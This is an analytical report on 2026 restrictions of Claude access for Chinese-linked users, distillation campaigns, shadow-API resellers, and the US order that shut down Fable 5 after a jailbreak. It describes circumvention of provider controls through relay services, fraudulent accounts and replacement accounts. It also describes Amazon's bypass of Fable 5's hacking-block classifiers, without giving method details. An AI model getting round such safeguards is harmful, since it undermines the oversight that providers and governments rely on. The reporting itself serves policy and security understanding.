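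Cook also predicted that people would ask whether other providers should do the same. More than a year later, none of Anthropic's main American rivals has adopted a similar bar. OpenAI and Google were supplying Chinese groups in the summer of 2026, and Microsoft was negotiating a large new sale to ByteDance in November. OpenAI tightened its rules on 20 November, when it began screening third-party services that connect users directly to its models. EconoTimes says the review covers these partners' safeguards and how they investigate suspected violations, but does not mention who owns them.

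The security case for Anthropic's rule is weaker because a subsidiary that loses Claude can buy another American frontier model, often from a larger company. If the subsidiary was working for the Chinese military, the military loses little. The rule still protects Claude from distillation. It could also have set an example, but so far no large competitor has followed it.

### Reactions in China

Many Chinese companies already had reason to use Chinese models, and others tried to keep their access to Claude. Anthropic responded to the reported workarounds in 2026 by stepping up its detection of indirect access. According to Zhou, Anthropic admits in its share-sale filing that third parties have circumvented its controls.

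The Chinese government had less at stake, because Anthropic had never offered Claude in China and the rule removed nothing Beijing had approved. The filing warns that China may adopt reciprocal measures against American models, which suggests that in October 2026 Anthropic still saw retaliation mainly as a future risk.

A common argument in the Chinese debate is that American restrictions promote the alternatives to American models. In *US Anthropic ban is best advert for Chinese AI*, a South China Morning Post column, Lo (2026) argues that denying Anthropic's latest models to non-Americans draws the world's attention to China's open-source models. Lo was writing about the US government's order of June 2026, which affected users everywhere. The argument is weaker for the ownership rule, because a German or Brazilian firm with local owners lost nothing in 2025 and had no new reason to switch,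 though it is stronger for Chinese-owned firms abroad, such as Volvo.

### The critics' case

Critics say Anthropic was conducting foreign policy without a mandate. No US law required the rule, and the Treasury had not sanctioned most of the companies it affected. Critics object that a few executives in San Francisco decided that a Swedish carmaker was a security risk because of its owners, and that the carmaker's only recourse is a private arbitrator applying terms Anthropic wrote. Defenders answer that any company may choose its customers, and that selling to the subsidiaries would also have been a choice with consequences for national security. That answer is good enough while customers have comparable alternatives. It becomes less convincing as fewer companies make frontier models and more businesses depend on them, so the question of who should decide applies to more than this rule.

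Another complaint is that Anthropic presents a commercial advantage as security. Several of the companies most affected are its competitors. Distillation would help them sell cheaper models, and Anthropic's own filing lists that among the risks to its business, next to the risks to national security. Kommersant reports that the stricter approach of 2026 also had a commercial motive, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and needed to remove revenue from customers who broke its regional policy. The rule cost Anthropic sales that its rivals could pick up, but it could still have had a commercial motive, since slowing down a cheap competitor could be worth more than a few hundred million dollars. The motives are hard to separate. Anthropic also refuses to serve a shipping line's subsidiary, though it has no competitive reason to, which makes that case a better test of its motives than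 an AI company's subsidiary.

Critics also call the rule discrimination by origin. The written rule concerns residence and ownership, and Kommersant's summary states that citizenship is not a criterion. This criticism grew stronger in October 2026, when users reported that Anthropic had blocked their accounts after they verified their identity with Russian documents. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) found such reports on Reddit, X and Telegram. One came from a paying subscriber in New Zealand, according to Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026), which adds that Anthropic had not confirmed nationality as the cause.

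Holders of Chinese passports had mixed experiences. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) describes one user who passed the review with a Chinese passport but later lost access. Another was approved on 31 October, faced a second review on 12 November and then lost the account. Others passed the check and kept using Claude. A general ban on Chinese passports would not produce that pattern. Anthropic may ask for identification after someone uses Claude from an unsupported region or resells access, so some of the closed accounts may have broken the rules on location or resale. Reviewers may also treat a Russian or Chinese passport as a sign that the user lives in Russia or China, which would hurt emigrants most. By 12 November Anthropic had not published how many identity checks it had made or how many accounts it had closed. Without those numbers,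 broken down by passport and country of residence, outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

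## Resale and distillation after the bans

OpenAI's block and Anthropic's ownership rule made it harder for people and companies in China to buy American models directly. Many kept using the models, often through unofficial relay services. Anthropic says that several Chinese AI companies also used Claude on a very large scale to train competing models.

### The relay market

*America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) draws on Zilan Qian's profile of this market. The customers include professors, students, programmers and hobbyists as well as AI companies. Some pay 70 to 90 percent less than the official price for Claude.

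If the bans had made access scarce, resale prices should have risen above official prices. Discounts to a tenth of the official price suggest that supply was plentiful in mid-2026, but they have other causes too. Some relay services sell Chinese AI companies records of customers' requests and Claude's answers, which may include private data. Others charge for a frontier model and deliver a cheaper one.

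Large companies had other ways to get access. The Financial Times found that Ant gave employees corporate Claude accounts through its Singapore entity and that ByteDance reimbursed engineers for personal subscriptions, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*. Both practices broke Anthropic's terms but reportedly did not break US or Chinese law, so Anthropic can do little except close the accounts. Relay services also breach Chinese rules on AI services, and Chinese police have acted against some of them.

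### What the buyers get

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) carried out the first systematic audit of relay services, which they call shadow APIs. They counted a service as a shadow API if it sold access through its own accounts, served regions the model provider had closed off, and did not disclose where it sent requests.

To find such services, the team started with papers from two AI conferences in 2024. Of 2,113 papers with public code, 92 used a language model through an API, and 21 of those 92 used at least one shadow API. The team then searched the code-sharing site GitHub for those shadow APIs' web addresses, and repeated the search with each new service until no more papers or services turned up. It found 17 services and 187 papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. Most of the papers' authors worked in places with restricted access, such as China.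 Individuals without a verifiable identity ran 15 of the services, and four had closed by the time the team wrote up its results.

The team tested three popular services in depth. It bought access to the same eight models from each, 24 cases in all. To identify the model that answered, it used a fingerprinting program, which sends a fixed set of questions and compares the answers with those of known models. In 11 of the 24 cases (46 percent), the answers matched a different model from the one on sale. In three more, the program identified the right model, but the match was unusually poor.

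| What the customer apparently got | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A weaker model | 6 | GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight Chinese model, sold as GPT-5 |
| A stronger or newer model | 4 | GPT-5 sold as GPT-5 mini |
| Another version of the same model | 1 | DeepSeek-V3 from March 2025 sold as the current DeepSeek-Chat |

Only the six cases in the first row look like cheating for profit. A reseller has no obvious reason to deliver a more expensive model than the customer paid for, so careless routing or fingerprinting errors may explain the next four. Fingerprinting errors cannot explain most of the 11 cases, though. In the team's tests on models it controlled, the program wrongly flagged an honest service 3 percent of the time, so 24 honest cases would produce fewer than one false alarm on average.

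Even when a reseller supplied the advertised model, the answers could be much worse. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered 84 percent of a set of medical exam questions through the official API but only about 37 percent through the three services, although the fingerprint matched Gemini 2.5 Flash on all three. The services may have changed the model's settings or cut its answers short, but the audit could not establish the cause.

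A paper that used these services to measure how well GPT-5 reasons may have measured a small open-weight model instead, and neither its authors nor its readers can tell. Safety research has the same problem. The team tried a known jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent, and scored how harmful the answers were. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 through the official API and about 0.67 through the resellers, so a study that used a reseller would have made the model look safer than it was.

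The audit does not show how many of the 187 papers are wrong. Zhang and colleagues tested three of the 17 services, and those three may have behaved differently when the papers' experiments were run. Nobody can now check the services that have closed. Still, about a quarter of the API users in the first sample had gone through a reseller, which is a lot for people whose work depends on knowing which model they are testing.

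### How distillation works

The records that relay services sell are valuable because AI companies can use them for distillation, which trains one model (the student) on the answers of another (the teacher). A small Chinese project from 2024, which Reuters found in a review of Chinese documents, shows the steps (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026).

1. The developer collects questions of a kind that its own model answers badly.
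2. It puts them to the teacher and saves the answers. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model.
3. It throws out bad answers and turns the rest into training examples. The Shanghai team translated its answers with another OpenAI model, which gave it 10,750 examples in two languages.
4. It trains the student on the examples, adjusting the student's weights so that it becomes more likely to produce the teacher's answer to each question. The student here was Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

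If this works, the student also gets better at similar questions outside the examples. Answers that include the teacher's reasoning are especially useful because the student can learn the intermediate steps as well as the result. A teacher can also grade the student's own attempts, and the developer can then train the student to score higher.

A company can copy part of a model's ability without having its weights by distilling it, which means training another model, the student, on its answers. If the provider later cuts the company off, the company gets no more answers but keeps the student. If the company publishes the student's weights, anyone else can use that ability too.

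Distillation does not reproduce everything a leading model can do, and it still takes computing power. The Shanghai researchers also warned that relying on it too heavily could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. Distillation is generally legal, and AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is about companies that use fake accounts to distil a competitor's model against the competitor's terms.

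### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic published most of the available numbers in two reports. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* named seven companies and gave the number of exchanges (a request and its answer) for five of them.

| Company | Exchanges in the February report | Exchanges in the September report |
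|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | Not named | Over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Named, no count |

The September counts add up to about 190 million. This is the source of the "nearly 200 million" in press reports such as Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026).

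Between the two reports, Anthropic wrote to two US senators about Alibaba. The letter, dated 10 June, listed 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts from 22 April to 5 June, according to Ofonagoro (2026), in *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. That period overlaps with the one in the September report, so the two figures should not be added together. If both counts are complete, more than 120 million of Alibaba's exchanges came after 5 June, when Anthropic already knew about the campaign. But the first count may be too low, because Anthropic may have linked some of the earlier traffic to Alibaba only after writing the letter. Either way, the bans did not end the campaign at once. Anthropic says that when it banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to another.

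Anthropic accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly forwarding their customers' requests to Claude and saving the results. Anthropic says Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests over ten days from customers who thought they were using its Kimi model. One of these customers, whom Anthropic considers likely to be linked to the Chinese army, asked whether a person under video surveillance was behaving abnormally.

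Anthropic also links distillation to the relay market. It says that SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, bought records of conversations with Claude from data vendors, and that MiniMax set up a relay service behind a shell company. The service offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own. Anthropic concludes that the service was meant to collect training data. That is a reasonable inference, but a company could also run such a service to make money.

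### What the counts can prove

The figures are good evidence that Anthropic's country and ownership rules did not keep large Chinese users out. Anthropic says it traced the campaigns through network addresses, account data and, in some cases, other companies that had seen the same activity. In February it matched data from Moonshot's accounts to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the accusations, and outsiders cannot check its records. But it named the companies and gave details they are in a position to deny, so they could embarrass it if it were wrong.

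The figures are much weaker evidence of how much the companies gained. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by SCSP, a US think tank sympathetic to Anthropic's concerns, warns that the earlier counts were lower bounds and covered different periods. The same is true of the September figures. DeepSeek's count is about half of Moonshot's, but it covers two weeks while Moonshot's covers up to three months, so DeepSeek's daily rate was more than three times as high.

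The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of how much a student model learns, because that depends on what the developer asked and what it kept. The Shanghai team built its whole training set from about 5,000 answers. In one ten-day period, Zhipu used most of its roughly 3 million exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. Other requests were ordinary programming work, and Alibaba also had Claude help with its research.

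SCSP adds that using a relay service does not prove distillation, since a student in Beijing may only want help with an essay. This caveat matters much more for estimates of distillation based on the size of the relay market than for traffic that Anthropic has traced to a particular AI company.

### Evidence from Chinese documents, and the replies

Reuters found evidence of distillation that does not depend on Anthropic. It reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. In an April 2025 paper, for example, Alibaba researchers described using OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for smaller Qwen models. Researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan did something similar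 with GPT-4o in February 2026.

The people who did this work published it openly, which suggests that they considered it normal. The documents confirm that Chinese companies trained models on answers from American models, but not the fake accounts or the size of the campaigns. The examples AsiaOne describes used OpenAI's models rather than Claude. Government documents encourage distillation in general but do not tell companies to distil American models.

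An earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, published in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), found that Chinese military researchers had trained systems on the output of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. This makes Anthropic's worry about military use more concrete than it was in 2025, though the review does not show that the researchers got the output from a Chinese-owned subsidiary.

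The accused companies have said little. Alibaba had not responded to Global Times when the newspaper covered the June letter, and it did not respond to Reuters in November. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), the newspaper's article, instead quotes Tian Feng, a former head of the research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic also accused three months later. Tian blamed American anxiety about losing technological dominance. He also said that the whole industry uses distillation, which is true but doesn't answer the charge about fraudulent accounts.

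Chinese officials made the same argument in private. At a meeting in Chengdu in July, they told US Commerce Department officials that distillation was a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments.

### Detection in 2026

Providers responded by looking for patterns across accounts, because a request for help with data analysis looks ordinary until hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of near-identical ones. In February Anthropic said it had built programs to recognise such patterns, was sharing information with other AI companies and cloud providers, and had tightened checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups.

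By September Anthropic was trying to link suspicious accounts to an organisation and act against them together, because new accounts kept replacing the ones it banned. It had also made Claude's answers less useful for training other models. Claude now gives customers a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text. This makes copying harder, but it also means that honest developers see less of how Claude reached an answer.

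These measures seem to have had some effect, but part of that effect was to push distillers to other models. Anthropic says Zhipu first tried to copy the hacking abilities of Claude Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model, but gave up because of the safeguards. Zhipu's staff then switched to an older Claude model and to another American company's best model, which they thought had weaker protection. In November, Reuters reported that Moonshot had started to distil Google's and Meta's models as OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*).

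A provider that blocks distillation protects its own model, but it slows a Chinese developer only to the extent that the other models available to distill from are worse. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once it has been released. In July, Uren expected any US government restriction short of an outright ban to have limited effect, because companies could make too much money by getting round it. He thought penalties for particular companies were more promising, but doubted that the US government would risk its relations with China to impose them.

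### Does tighter blocking slow Chinese developers?

In late November 2026, several outlets reported that the crackdown on distillation was helping to slow Chinese AI model rollouts. The most specific claim came from The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). According to that report, DeepSeek's researchers estimated internally in October that they were about three to six months behind the best US models, and that the gap could grow to nine months if they lost all access to distillation.

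The News International does not name a source for the nine-month estimate. It probably comes from The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future*, which covered the same pressure on the same companies that month. As The News International reports it, the estimate was about distillation alone, but that context was soon lost. The headline of Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) gives the figure alongside export controls, chips and the distillation crackdown, so a reader could easily take it as the combined effect of all three.

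The other reports are about delayed models. Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5, a very large model, in November. According to *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026), the company was hoping to finish by the end of the year when Reuters reported the delay on 26 November. Moonshot's next model, Kimi K4, might not appear until mid-2027. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) traces these reports to Reuters and The Information and notes that all the details came from insiders, so the many articles that repeated the reports don't independently confirm them.

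The US tightened chip limits in the same month. Since 19 November, it has required licences for advanced chips in foreign data centres that rent a lot of computing power to Chinese companies. The reports give different causes for different delays.

| Reported effect | Apparent first source | Cause given |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's lag could grow to nine months | Probably The Information | Complete loss of distillation |
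| GLM-5.5 misses November | Reuters, from insiders | Blocks on distillation, according to The News International |
| GLM-5.5 could slip into 2027 | Reuters, from one insider | The chip rule |
| Kimi K4 could slip to mid-2027 | Reuters and The Information, from insiders | Loss of computing power abroad |

The dates support this division for GLM-5.5. A company planning a November release would have done most of the training before the 19th, so the new rule can hardly explain the missed date. Blocks on distillation, which providers had been tightening all year, could explain it, but so could older chip limits or the ordinary technical problems that often delay large models. The possible slip into 2027 is easier to attribute to the rule, because an insider directly blamed it.

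Moonshot has found other models to distil, but chips look like a larger problem. It relied on Nvidia chips abroad to develop its previous model, Kimi K3, and expects the gap between major models to grow from six months to twelve or more if it loses that computing power entirely.

The two causes are also hard to separate because each makes the other worse. Distillation lets a developer with few chips get more out of them. Anthropic argues that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips, so a shortage also limits how much a company can do with the answers it collects. A lab that loses access to both chips and distillation could fall behind by more than the sum of the two effects, and the reported delays would not show how much each contributed.

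### How much distillation matters

Estimates of China's lag vary too much to confirm DeepSeek's figure. The research group Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, put the lag at six to 18 months in July 2026 and blamed it mainly on limited computing power (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a performance gap of about 3 percent, the smallest on record. A nine-month lag would be a setback for DeepSeek, but Chinese developers have been further behind than that within the past few years.

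A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one of several factors, along with better engineering, algorithms and data. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) accepts that answers from a frontier model are an efficient way to start training a student model to reason, but argues that Chinese progress would continue without them.

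Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. If companies with so much less computing power stay within months of the frontier, they must be making up for it in other ways. Distillation is one plausible explanation, along with talent and efficient methods.

The gap has also moved in ways that blocking does not easily explain. SCSP tracks it on an index that Epoch AI compiles from more than 50 benchmarks. The American lead fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, a period that includes OpenAI's block of July 2024. It had risen to about 9 by November 2025, before Anthropic announced its main measures against distillation. A later comparison put Kimi K3 five points behind Claude Fable 5. The gap can therefore change by several points for reasons other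 than blocking, though the stricter blocking of 2026 may still have had an effect.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, suggest separating what Chinese developers can do with their own chips, people and data from what they get from the United States. They single out distillation because it may matter a lot and is relatively fixable. DeepSeek's researchers were apparently trying to estimate the same thing from the inside, which makes their figure the most useful one available, even second-hand. But it assumes a complete cut-off, and that had not happened by late November 2026, when Moonshot could still turn to Google's and Meta's models.

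## The US order that shut down Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic chose on their own to cut off China and a few other countries, but on 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to deny every foreign national access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Within five hours, Anthropic had switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Public access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July. According to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026), the order was the first time the government had used export controls to halt access to a commercial model already in wide public use.

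### From release to shutdown

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic gave it only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive security work. Fable 5, the public version, had safeguards that included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check a conversation and block requests that look like hacking.

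Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had told the government the release date several times and heard no objection (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

That week researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak in Fable 5, and Amazon told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials urged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. Jassy also told Bessent that he worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, not only Anthropic's.

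Officials say they spent hours on Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. Anthropic's side says the company was told in a call at 1 pm Washington time to take both models down within 90 minutes. At 5:21 pm, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before giving either model to anyone abroad, or to a foreign national anywhere, including its own employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lawyers call this an is-informed letter, which privately notifies one company that it now needs a licence for a given export.

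One customer timed the shutdown with a script he wrote that sent "hi" to Fable 5 about once a minute (Willison, 2026, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*). The model answered just before 9:58 pm. At 9:59 pm he got an error message with advice to use Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that the order did not cover.

### Why Americans lost access too

CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that Lutnick did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

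The usual checks on location and payment could not have identified a French engineer in Boston as a foreign national. Identity documents would not have established every user's citizenship either, because an ordinary American driving licence doesn't prove citizenship and many Americans have no passport.

Business customers made the problem worse because when a company builds Fable 5 into its own product, Anthropic can identify the company but not necessarily the person using it. A Boston hospital that had given its staff access, for example, would have had to check their citizenship before any of them could log in again. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they now needed such controls.

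It is also unclear whom Anthropic would have had to exclude. Anthropic wrote of "any foreign national", while Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported that only US citizens could keep access. The usual deemed-export rules treat permanent residents like citizens, so if the letter followed them, checking passports alone would have wrongly excluded all green card holders.

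With a few months' notice, Anthropic could probably have built a nationality check, though many users would have refused to provide their documents. It could also have kept the models running for a few organisations that already knew their employees' citizenship. It had no time to do either on a Friday evening, when mistakes carried criminal penalties and, by its own account, it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people.

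### Two accounts of the cause

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and his former AI "czar", gave the administration's side on X the next day. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises his post. Anthropic had already given its side on Friday night in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The table also draws on what officials and people close to Anthropic told reporters.

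| | Officials and Sacks | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| **The finding** | A partner trusted by both sides got past the safeguards that separate Fable from Mythos's hacking abilities | A narrow bypass exposed a few minor software flaws that were already known |
| **Its seriousness** | Any bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon is serious | Other public models find the same flaws without a bypass |
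| **The request** | Fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model | Take both models down within 90 minutes |
| **The response** | Amodei refused, putting a consumer product ahead of safety | The company explained that the finding did not justify a recall |
| **The order** | A reluctant last resort | Probably a misunderstanding |

Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, argued in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that the two accounts cannot both be true. But they conflict less than he suggests. Anthropic openly said that it did not think the finding justified a recall, which is close to what Sacks calls a refusal. The two sides mainly disagree about how serious the jailbreak was and whether Anthropic had a fair chance to fix it.

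The available evidence on how serious the flaws were favours Anthropic. It later tested Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all three could find the flaws described in Amazon's report. Anthropic also showed the report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security. She told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the contents. According to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), the administration described the researcher Anthropic had brought in as a "radical Democrat", which does not address the technical point.

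But most of this evidence comes from Anthropic or from someone it chose to consult. Anthropic also acknowledged on 30 June that Fable 5 had, in one case, written code to show how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Its first statement had left this out. Security teams use such demonstrations to understand and repair flaws, and attackers can use them as a starting point. Anthropic said that every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

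It is harder to say whether Anthropic had a fair chance to fix the jailbreak. By 30 June it had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases. So a fix was possible, as Sacks had insisted, but hardly within 90 minutes. Officials wanted Anthropic to take Fable 5 offline while it worked on a fix, and it could have done so. But according to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials also demanded safeguards that nobody could bypass during the talks. Many security experts say no developer knows how to build such safeguards.

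### What the public could check

Lutnick's letter warned that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. The letter gave no facts to support this warning. Amazon would not discuss its conversations with the government, so the public learned about its findings only from people who had seen the report on them.

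Officials may have had other reasons. Albergotti's source said the White House suspected a China-linked group had already gained access to Mythos. Albergotti could not establish which group it was or why the White House suspected it. Anthropic said officials never raised Chinese access in their talks about the jailbreak and the export controls.

The Washington Post's reporting, which Herrera and Nolan summarise, suggests that distrust had been building for weeks. The government had approved 111 organisations, many of them overseas, for access to Mythos. Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. Anthropic cut the company off when officials asked. Some reports identified it as SK Telecom, which denied any link with China. *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's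 Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026) reports that officials had already considered export controls at that point. The National Security Agency was pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. If these reports are right, some officials already wanted controls before Amazon's finding gave them an opportunity to impose them.

On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the U.S. House of Representatives sent Lutnick a letter containing twelve questions, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked, among other things, what evidence there was of a military intelligence risk, whether his department had tested other companies' models to the same standard, and whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem.

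At a House hearing on 14 July, Jeffrey Kessler partly explained the basis for the order. Kessler heads BIS, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the order was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and that such evaluations were the job of the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the decision and said the law did not require them to.

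The government has not published such an evaluation. The only public account of CAISI's opinion comes from Anthropic, which says the centre's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". If this is accurate, it is awkward for the government, because the order was supposedly justified by the inadequacy of the old safeguards. In August, five Democratic senators were still asking for the standards behind such decisions (U.S. Senate letter, 2026).

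### The quarrel with the Pentagon

Critics of the order point to an earlier dispute. The Pentagon wanted a contract that let it use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose", but Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and in early March the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label it had never given an American firm. Anthropic is challenging the label in court.

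Dean Ball, who briefly worked on AI policy for Trump, said he could not tell whether the June order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery" (Kahn, 2026, in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Two days after the shutdown, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that every passing day showed the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out (Fortune, 2026). Sacks said it was wrong to connect the two disputes.

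The evidence that revenge was the main motive is weak. The government had worked with Anthropic on the release of Mythos in the spring, and according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), Anthropic's engineers reportedly help the National Security Agency use Mythos against adversaries. Two weeks after the order, OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, although OpenAI had no such quarrel with the Pentagon. The Commerce Department lifted the order after 18 days, while the court case was still going on.

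Bad relations may still have affected how officials acted. They gave a company they already distrusted 90 minutes and, according to Anthropic, only spoken evidence, while OpenAI got a request and a staged release. Anthropic had also described Mythos as too dangerous for the public, which weakened its grounds for objecting when officials worried about a gap in the barrier between Mythos and Fable.

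### Customers, foreign staff and security teams

Most customers could switch to Opus 4.8 or a competitor's model, so the order mainly left them with a weaker model rather than none. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that UK hospitals had been piloting Fable 5 and that researchers had been studying it. The European Union had spent weeks negotiating for access to Mythos. Anthropic offered access in early June, and the EU lost it days later.

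Under the order, Anthropic's foreign employees could not use the models their company had built. Axios reported that the effects were immediate because many of the company's foreign-born workers need the models for their jobs. The AI critic Gary Marcus predicted that many Chinese-born researchers at American labs would return to China, but eighteen days is too short a time to test that prediction.

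The most organised protest came from security professionals. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, wrote an open letter asking the administration to reverse the order. Just over 40 people had signed it by Sunday evening, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), and nearly 150 by Tuesday. The signatories included security executives and researchers from Adobe, Zoom, Sophos and Nvidia. They wrote that Anthropic's models were "quite good" at finding flaws but "not uniquely good", and that the order had taken the best tools from defenders while attackers still had other tools. They also asked for an open, scientific process for judging AI risks (Bracy, in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*).

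Their argument is stronger for Fable 5 than for Mythos 5. Stamos himself said Fable could demonstrate individual flaws, but only the Mythos models could turn those demonstrations into fully autonomous attacks. If Amazon's technique had unlocked that ability in a public model, that would have been a good reason to act quickly. Neither side has shown that it did, and Stamos said Amazon was not claiming it could get Fable to search an entire operating system for flaws.

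The harm to defenders is also hard to measure. Krikorian reports that Firefox's developers fixed 271 bugs found with Mythos Preview, the version from April, in a single release. But across open-source software more widely, he writes, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to the projects responsible by late May, and only 97, about 6 percent, had been patched. If repairs are that far behind, going two or three weeks without a tool that finds more flaws probably did limited damage. The loss would matter more to a team that was in the middle of an investigation or used the model to write patches.

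Brian Hengesbaugh, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, advised businesses to plan for the sudden loss of a model as they would for other interruptions. The five senators warned that customers might turn to Chinese models instead. They noted that the share price of an unnamed Chinese AI company roughly doubled after the order. This is weak evidence of such a shift, because Chinese labs also released strong new models that week.

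### The settlement

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington over the first weekend, but by Tuesday 16 June the talks had stalled. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable 5 stayed offline.

Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. In his letter, which DW describes from a Reuters report, he said he did so because Anthropic had promised to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. He reserved the right to bring back the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. In public he said that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable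 5", although no law required his approval before a model's release.

Anthropic published a longer list of commitments:

- **Early access:** Government evaluators get to test important new models and their safeguards before a broad release, with help from Anthropic's staff.
- **Information:** Anthropic tells the government quickly about serious jailbreaks and misuse, and shares its threat reports before it publishes them.
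- **Research:** Anthropic sets up teams for joint work on government priorities and provides computing power for government tests.
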